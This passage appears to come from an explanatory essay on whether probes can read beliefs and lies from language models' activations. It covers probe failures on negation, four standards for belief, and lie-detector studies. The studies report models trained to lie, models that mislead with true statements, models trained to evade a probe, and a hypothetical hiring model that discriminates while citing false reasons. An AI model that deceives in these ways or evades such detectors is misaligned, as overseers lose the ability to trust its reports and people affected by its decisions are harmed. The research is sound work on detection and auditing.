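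But a probe can satisfy the formula without tracking truth. Suppose it gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negated one. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.0009, both close to the minimum of zero, yet the probe is right only half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann found something close to this when they tried the method on LLaMA. In the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and it was right 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which sentence contained the negation, but the same adjustment didn't work here.

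### What the failures show

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that training probes on negated sentences too would probably help, but negation is only the easiest confusion to remove. To train a probe on labelled sentences, people have to know which ones are true, so they must leave out claims such as "we are morally responsible for our choices". Among the settled claims that remain, the true ones also tend to be easy to check online and believed by most people in the West, so a probe could pick up any of these properties. Removing the labels doesn't help, because the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed, and the probability that it isn't, also add up to 1. This is the disjunction problem again, and it matters most for disputed claims, where people have most reason to want a probe.

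Even a probe that is always right may not reveal a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe trained to match the truth may turn a model's activations into correct answers that the model never uses.

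Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2023 by looking for a signal that stays consistent across negations and other combinations of sentences. They also tested whether the model uses the signal, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes. They asked a model whether a statement was true, then changed the apparent signal from "true" to "false" and checked whether the answer changed. This is the right kind of test, but the signal didn't always lie along the same direction in the model's activations. The direction seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. One explanation they considered is that models track truth separately for different types of statement.

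None of this shows that language models lack beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim it does. Researchers may have probed for the wrong thing.

### Probes for lies

Later research has focused on detecting lies by models. A lie is normally a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so researchers need examples where they know what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in Liars' Bench, a collection of transcripts from 2025, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This is a sensible working definition, but meeting it shows only that the model can produce the right answer, not that it believed that answer when it gave the wrong one.

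Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to study belief more directly by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Cooney confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that they carried over to new tasks. The paper tests four lie detectors: two probes, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that reads the written reasoning. When a prompt led a model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. On the 13 models trained to lie, only the judge still did well, and the other three did much worse. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, was 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident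 claims about what a model believes.

The difference may arise because a prompt that leads a model to lie also changes its activations in other ways, and a probe can detect those changes instead of the lie. Role-play causes a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose views contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 replies. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. If only the conspiracy theorist says false things, a probe can score well by recognising that character, but this doesn't work when the character also says true things.

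A model can also deceive without saying anything false, just as someone who has eaten most of a cake can mislead by truthfully saying that they had a slice. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead in this way, so a detector that looks for falsehoods can miss the deception. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates that developers can also deliberately train a model to evade a particular probe. The paper recommends using its own method, which looks for knowledge a model won't reveal, as one of several signals in an audit.

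### Four standards for belief

Economists can find out what people think is likely by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They propose four standards for whether an internal state counts as a belief, and a state can meet each one more or less fully.

The first requirement is accuracy. On settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the state should usually match the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. The model can still be wrong about harder questions, just as we can interpret a foreigner's remarks about the weather without assuming that they understand monetary policy.

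Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. It should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but we would struggle to read them.

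Finally, use requires the internal state to help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is some evidence that it uses the state. Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effects depend on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things.

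A state could meet every standard except use, which tree rings also fail. For example, a network could keep an accurate and coherent record of which sentences are true, on every subject, without any later step depending on it. A probe could read the record perfectly, but the record would not be the network's belief, just as an encyclopedia's entries are not the encyclopedia's beliefs. Tree rings fail uniformity as well, since they are evidence about little besides the tree's age and growing seasons.

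The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of a representation that is not a belief. The model clearly uses the count, but only for a narrow purpose, and the count doesn't mark claims on other subjects as true or false.

### Contains, uses, believes

People discussing these results often confuse three claims of increasing strength. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a future in which language models interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether such a model discriminates against women.

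The weakest claim is that the model contains information about each candidate's sex. An auditor can show this with a probe that works on new applications, provided they also use controls such as an untrained network. But almost any model that reads first names contains this information, so finding it is hardly evidence of discrimination.

A stronger claim is that the model uses a state that stands for the candidate's sex. To show this, the auditor has to change the state and see whether the recommendations change, while checking that the edit hasn't disturbed other information, such as experience. The auditor also needs cases that separate sex from traits that usually go with it. If more women than men in the applications have taken career breaks, the state may stand for career breaks instead. Testing it on men who have taken breaks and women who haven't would help decide which it stands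 for.

The strongest of the three claims is that the model believes that women would do the job less well. Such a belief would have to represent a proposition that can be true or false, not just a property of one candidate. It would also have to combine with other states and affect what the model does in different situations, such as writing a reference or assigning people to projects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. A model's outputs must be consistent enough that goals best explain them. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Saying that a model knows something goes further, since on most accounts a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and not true by luck.

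Different decisions depend on different claims. The second claim is enough to show that the hiring model treats women unfairly, whatever it believes, but accusing a model of lying requires something close to the third.

### Dismissing what a machine uses

Another mistake is to dismiss good evidence because the system is a machine. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two arguments of this kind. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that such a model only predicts which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. He allowed that it contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

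Both arguments rely on the redescription fallacy, which treats a model's training task as everything the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to saying that an investor has no beliefs about companies because all she does is maximise profit. But their reply shows only that a model might track the truth in order to predict text. The benefits of tracking the truth don't always outweigh the drawbacks, and biologists have described conditions in which selection doesn't favour learning about the environment at all. So experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model tracks the truth.

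The comparison with an encyclopedia fits information that a model merely stores, but not the board state in the Othello network. When researchers changed that state, the network's moves changed to suit the new board, whereas nothing in an encyclopedia responds to its entries. Neuroscientists accept similar evidence about area MT in monkeys, where stimulating neurons shifts what the animal reports seeing. Anyone who calls the Othello result mere correlation needs to explain why the monkey result is different. Saying that the network is only a machine doesn't explain the difference, but there are principled answers, such as that only evolved functions count or that neither case involves content.

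### What the mistakes cost

Mistaking information for belief gives people false confidence in a test. Suppose a lie detector is right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest replies, which is as good as the best detector in Cooney's test on models that had learned to lie. If a company uses it to check 10,000 replies, 100 of which are lies, it will catch 82 lies and miss 18. It will also flag 1,782 honest replies, so only about one flag in 23 will be correct. A probe that works on prompted lies but not on trained ones is more dangerous, because a company could test it on prompted lies and then trust it to clear a model that learned to deceive in training.

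Attributing knowledge to a model that lacks it can also lead to the wrong remedy. If a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine because it has no reliable information about the medicine, it needs better information, and training it to be honest won't help. Even if a probe shows that the activations contain the right dose, a hospital can't assume that the model will use that dose when a doctor phrases the question differently.

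Under-attribution leaves people with only the model's own account of itself. A hiring model might reject women because of their sex while generating explanations that cite their experience. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't reflect how it made them. An auditor who assumes that nothing inside the model could stand for a candidate's sex has no reason to run the experiment that would expose the discrimination. The same assumption is risky when a model's output denies knowing how to make a dangerous substance. The model may lack the information, or training may have stopped it from giving the information in answer to that question but not from using it to answer others.
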